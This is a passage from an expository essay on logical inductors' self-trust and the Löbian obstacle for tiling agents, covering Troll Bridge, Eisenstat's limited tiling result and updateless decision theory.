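Now let X_n be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false, and let the weight be a gradual version of "the price of φ_n on day f(n) is above p". As in the introspection theorem, the weight is 0 up to p and reaches 1 at p + δ_n, where δ_n is a small margin. Whenever the weight is positive, the later price is above p. The second expectation is therefore at least p times the expected weight, up to an error that tends to 0. This gives the self-trust theorem:

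E_n("X_n · w_{f(n)}") ≥ p · E_n("w_{f(n)}") − ε_n, with ε_n → 0.

Dividing by the expected weight gives the informal version, which is that today's probability of φ_n, conditional on its later price being above p, is at least about p. In the example, with p just below 0.9, the probability that φ_n is true and has a later price of 0.9 must be at least about 0.45. It would be only 0.25 if the later price depended on a coin toss.

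Dividing by the expected weight justifies the informal version of the theorem only when that weight stays above some fixed positive level. If the market becomes nearly certain that the later price will not exceed p, the expected weight tends to 0, and the inequality then holds trivially, whatever the conditional probability is.

### Later prices that are predictably wrong

The weight has to be gradual because some sentences make their own later prices wrong. Let φ_n be a sentence that Γ proves equivalent to

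"P_{f(n)}(φ_n) < 0.5".

This is a price-liar about a later day. The argument for the same-day price-liar shows that the price on day f(n) tends to 0.5. Today's price must match the expected later price, so it tends to 0.5 too.

With a sharp threshold, self-trust would require the price of "φ_n is true and its later price is at least 0.5" to be at least half the price of "φ_n's later price is at least 0.5", up to a vanishing error. Γ refutes the first sentence, so its price tends to 0. The second is equivalent to the negation of φ_n, so its price tends to 0.5 and the required lower bound tends to 0.25. The sharp version of the theorem is therefore false. It would also be undesirable, because anyone who learns that the later price is at least 0.5 should conclude that φ_n is false.

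The gradual weight avoids this problem. If p = 0.5, the weight is positive only when the later price is above 0.5, and reaches 1 only at 0.5 + δ_n. The later price is so close to 0.5 that the expected weight tends to 0, so the theorem places no constraint on today's price. If p = 0.49 and the margin is 0.005, the weight is 1 for all large n, whether φ_n is true or false. The theorem then requires today's price to be at least about 0.49, and today's price meets that requirement.

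As Garrabrant and colleagues describe the result, an inductor assigns φ_n a probability of almost 0 given that φ_n's later price is exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 given that the later price is extremely close to 0.5. An inductor can therefore trust its later prices in general while expecting a particular one to be wrong.

### How this differs from trust in proofs

The reflection instance □φ → φ means that if φ is provable, then φ holds. By Löb's theorem, Γ proves this instance only when it proves φ. A logical inductor with self-trust gives φ a high probability conditional on φ having a high price later, and this does not require Γ to prove φ.

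One reason is that self-trust does not require φ to be true whenever its later price is high. If the later price is 0.9, φ may still be false in a tenth of cases. Löb's argument requires that a high later price imply φ, with the same sharp threshold at every step, and self-trust provides neither the implication nor the threshold.

Another reason is that Γ can always prove what the price on day f(n) is, whereas a provability claim may be independent of Γ. This affects how close to certainty each kind of trust can come. By the self-trust theorem, the expected weight of cases in which φ_n is false despite having a later price above p is at most about 1 − p, which we can make as small as we like by choosing p close to 1. But for a refutable φ, the limiting price of the reflection instance is always 1 − c, where c is the inconsistency price.

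In one respect, a logical inductor still trusts proofs more than its own later beliefs. If proofs have a length limit, its probability for "if φ_n has a proof within the limit, then φ_n" tends to 1, whereas a later probability of 0.6 for φ_n supports a current probability of only about 0.6.

### The Löbian obstacle

Trust in later reasoning matters in practice when an agent can build other agents or rewrite its own program. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* is about how an agent can trust that the agents it creates, and the agents they create, will keep to its objective. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), "tiling" expresses the idea that a property should repeat over time as a tile repeats across a plane.

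Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 work on tiling was about agents that act only on proofs. Let G be the claim that the goal is achieved. Agent A takes an action only if it has a proof in the theory Γ that the action leads to G. A is considering whether to build agent B, which also uses Γ and follows the same rule.

1. A may build B only if it can prove that doing so leads to G. For this it must prove that whatever B does leads to G.
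2. A knows B's program. It can therefore prove that if B takes action b, then Γ proves "b leads to G".
3. To conclude that b leads to G, A needs the sentence "if Γ proves that b leads to G, then b leads to G". This is a reflection instance.
4. By Löb's theorem, Γ proves this instance only if it already proves that b leads to G.

So A must first prove, for each action B might take, that the action leads to G. A cannot rule out a harmful action by proving that B will find no proof in favour of it, because Γ never proves a sentence unprovable. If A has to evaluate every possible action in advance, there is little point in building B. Demski and colleagues take the "Vingean Principle" from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Under this principle, a theory of trust must allow for an agent that cannot predict exactly what its successor will do.

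If A used a stronger theory, such as Γ with all of Γ's reflection instances added as axioms, it could approve a successor that uses Γ. But that successor could approve only agents with theories weaker than Γ. An agent that wanted ten generations of successors would have to start with about ten layers of additional axioms, and the last generation could not approve a successor.

Suppose instead that B considers only proofs of at most k symbols. Γ then proves every reflection instance that A needs, but the obvious proof goes through B's entire search. An agent that acts only on proofs may therefore have to do as much work as its successor. An agent that acts on an inductor's prices can become confident in its successors without doing this work. Suppose the nth successor in an efficiently computable sequence acts only on proofs of at most f(n) symbols, and each successor has a fixed number of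 possible actions. The price of "if the nth successor finds such a proof, the action leads to the goal" then tends to 1, even if checking the search would take far longer than n days.

### Is proof the right test of trust?

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the obstacle results from a mistaken definition of trust, which requires an agent to prove within its formal theory that the theory's theorems are true. On this view, anyone who uses a formal theory to make decisions must already believe that its theorems are true when interpreted as statements about the world. This belief is not part of the theory, because the theory does not contain its own interpretation. An agent that holds the belief can accept a proof from any source, including a successor.

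A critic in the comments replied that adding this belief to a theory L in effect creates a stronger system, L′. An agent with L′ can trust agents that reason only in L, but not agents that also hold the additional belief, so it cannot trust agents like itself. The critic also asked what the proposed agent would do differently, since the 2013 argument still applies if the agent's rule for acting stays the same. The essay's author answered that the successor's beliefs do not matter as long as it produces valid proofs in L.

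This answer is adequate if the successor only supplies proofs, as when an agent delegates a long calculation to a faster computer, but not if the successor must decide whether to build a third agent. The successor would then need the additional belief to approve the third agent, and the first agent would have to trust a decision based on more than L. The essay is right that confidence in a theory cannot come entirely from proofs within it, but it doesn't show how a chain of agents can pass that confidence on.

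In a logical inductor, day n's prices support relying on day f(n)'s prices, which in turn support relying on those of day f(f(n)). Each step uses the same theorem and the same theory, so trust does not weaken along the chain. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues note that he did not prove that probabilistic agents tile.

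One commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* doubts that the obstacle deserves priority. The commenter accepts that it matters for AI systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence, but would rather see work on systems whose learning algorithm has a fixed top level, which could still become very capable.

### From trusted prices to trusted choices

An agent could use an inductor's prices to estimate the utility of each action, then choose the action with the highest estimate. The self-trust theorem does not show that such an agent should trust its later choices. The theorem's error term tends to 0 at an unknown rate, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular day. An agent deciding on day 1,000 whether to rewrite itself cannot tell from the theorem whether that day's error is 0.001 or 0.5.

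Choices also depend on claims about actions the agent does not take. If an agent never crosses a bridge, then "if it crosses, it is rewarded" and "if it crosses, it is destroyed" are both trivially true. The agent could use conditional probabilities instead, but these require dividing by the probability that it crosses. If that probability is close to 0, a small error in either probability becomes a large error in the estimated utility.

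Sam Eisenstat proved a limited tiling result that avoids this difficulty by giving the agent a formula for its utility. On each turn the agent chooses 0 or 1, and the formula assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to every infinite sequence of choices. The formula is continuous, so a long enough initial run of choices fixes the utility to any desired accuracy. Single choices therefore matter less and less over time, and Eisenstat rescales the utility each turn so that the comparison between choosing 0 and choosing 1 does not become trivial.

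The result compares keeping control with following some efficiently computable list of choices for the next c turns and then resuming control. For any fixed c, the expected utility of keeping control is at least that of following the list, up to an error that tends to 0. The proof moves the comparison to a later turn, where the agent's rule already favours its own choice, and then moves it back. Both moves work because today's expectation matches the expected later expectation.

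Eisenstat's result depends on the strong assumption that the agent expects the same utility from "whatever I choose" as from the specific action it does choose, even after several turns in which something else made the choices. The result does not cover a successor as complex as the agent itself, because the alternative list cannot depend on the agent's later prices, which the agent cannot compute in advance. The number of turns c also cannot grow with time, because the errors may add up. An error of 0.001 per turn does little harm over ten turns, but over a thousand turns the total could equal the entire range of the utility.

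### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat also produced the results in *Troll Bridge*, which describes a decision problem where Löb's theorem leads an agent to reject a good action. The agent wants to get across a river. Crossing the bridge safely is worth +10, being blown up on it −10, and wading through the stream 0. A troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses it and PA is inconsistent.

The first agent, slightly simplified here, crosses if it finds a PA-proof that crossing yields +10, and otherwise takes the stream. Let K be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its utility is −10". PA proves K as follows.

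1. Suppose that K is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing yields +10. Since K is also provable, PA proves that the agent does not cross.
3. PA can check the proof that the agent found, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
5. This shows that if K is provable, then K is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves K.

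The agent takes the stream, which is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it cannot prove that PA is consistent. *Troll Bridge* objects to the agent's reasoning because the agent is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, even though PA is consistent and the bridge is safe.

One commenter defends the agent by arguing that if it crossed, it would have proved that crossing was safe, and so that PA was consistent. PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the explosion would follow. Another commenter replies that an observer who sees the agent cross should reason this way, but that the agent should not when deciding what to do.

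The defence is less convincing for an agent that can weigh risks. The second agent in *Troll Bridge* uses probabilities and gives probability 0 to anything PA refutes. It normally chooses the action with the highest expected utility and takes the stream if there is a tie. But under a "chicken rule", it immediately takes any action it is certain it will not take. Without such a rule, an agent that could prove it would not take an action could also prove that the action would be disastrous, and reject it for that reason. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

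Suppose again that K is provable and that the agent crosses. Its expected utility for crossing, if defined, is −10, less than the 0 it would get from the stream. It must therefore have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. This shows that K is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem, K is then provable, and the agent refuses to cross.

The result would be the same if being blown up meant losing only 0.000001. An agent that weighed the risks would accept that possible loss for a chance of gaining 10, but a circular argument has already made this agent certain of the loss, so it never weighs the risks.

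### Can an agent built on an inductor cross?

*Troll Bridge* states that an agent built on a logical inductor also eventually refuses to cross, but omits the proof. This agent faces the problem repeatedly and sometimes explores by choosing an action at random. If the agent crosses as a result of exploring, the troll blows up the bridge. The agent may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, then stop once it finds the Löbian argument.

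Once the agent stops crossing by choice, experience will not correct its expectation that crossing fails, because it then crosses only when it explores, and the troll always blows up the bridge on those crossings. If it had continued to cross by choice, nearly every crossing would have succeeded. Expecting failure and expecting success are both self-fulfilling, much as a price near 0 or near 1 is for the price truth-teller.

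*Passing Troll Bridge* examines how the market reaches one outcome or the other when a successful crossing is worth 1, an explosion 0, and staying put 0.5. It argues that standard logical inductors may be open to the Löbian failure because the market algorithm scales down a trader's orders according to how much the trader could lose in some plausible world. Once a proof of a sentence appears, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so a trader that buys it cannot lose money on it and can order any number of shares. These orders can overwhelm all the others. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion would therefore make the agent expect an explosion if it crosses, and so refuse to cross. This is the connection between proof and outcome that Löb's theorem requires.

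The post proposes capping the number of shares a trader can order, based on its budget and the least it could be worth. It also adds an "enforcer", a trader with a large initial budget that buys shares in successful crossings whenever they cost less than about 51 cents. This keeps the expected utility of crossing above 0.505. Staying put has a utility of 0.5, so the agent crosses. Nearly all its crossings then succeed, and the enforcer makes money.

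The argument assumes that the deductive process does not report explosions sooner or more often than successes. It also relies on a conjecture, which the post does not prove, that a gambler with favourable odds and a much larger budget will very probably never fall behind. The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some efficiently computable traders can exploit it. According to the post, it still satisfies all the theorems of the 2016 paper.

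Demski finds this kind of solution unprincipled. The agent can cross if its beliefs follow proofs less closely, but the usual standards for good beliefs favour following proofs more closely, since a trader who buys a proved sentence for less than a dollar makes a riskless profit. An agent that improved its beliefs by these standards would no longer be able to cross.

This objection seems right as a criticism of the cap on orders, but it also shows that good prices do not guarantee good choices. In a comment under *Troll Bridge*, its author suggests judging actions by experience instead of by what the agent can prove about them. An agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely would then expect to cross the next one safely, even if PA proves that crossing implies an explosion. The drawback is that the agent's estimate for an action it does not take may contradict a theorem.

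An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, can also cross. If its initial estimate of the reward for crossing is high enough, it crosses by choice, succeeds, and keeps crossing. If the estimate is low, it may never learn to cross, because every exploratory crossing fails. The probabilistic agent cannot learn to cross whatever probabilities it starts with, because it always accepts the Löbian argument against crossing.

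### What a positive result would need

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of choices. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other agent. The two can be the same agent at different times. On this definition, an agent can be certain that its later beliefs will be accurate and still not trust its later self.

Their example is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10. An agent that would refuse after heads therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss, even though its later belief that the coin landed heads would be correct.

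Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai in 2009, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. They sketch proofs that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, assuming, among other things, that the world does not punish agents merely for how they think. When the agent chooses one action at a time, it must also value "whatever action turns out to be best" at least as highly as the best action it can name. They acknowledge that this is a strong requirement, like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

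These proofs use expectations about the agent's own expectations, which logical inductors can supply. But an inductor is a poor starting point for an updateless agent, which acts on its earliest beliefs, because an inductor's early prices can be almost anything. The agent also needs probabilities for complete descriptions of its own later beliefs. On any given day, the market algorithm prices only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices would be too long to be one of them.

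Eisenstat's proposed modification, Bayesian logical induction, adds rules for the probabilities of these longer sentences. With these rules, the daily changes in price count as conditioning on an observation, so the modified inductor revises its beliefs as Demski wanted. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this, with some further constraints, will be enough to prove a tiling theorem for updateless agents with limited computing power.
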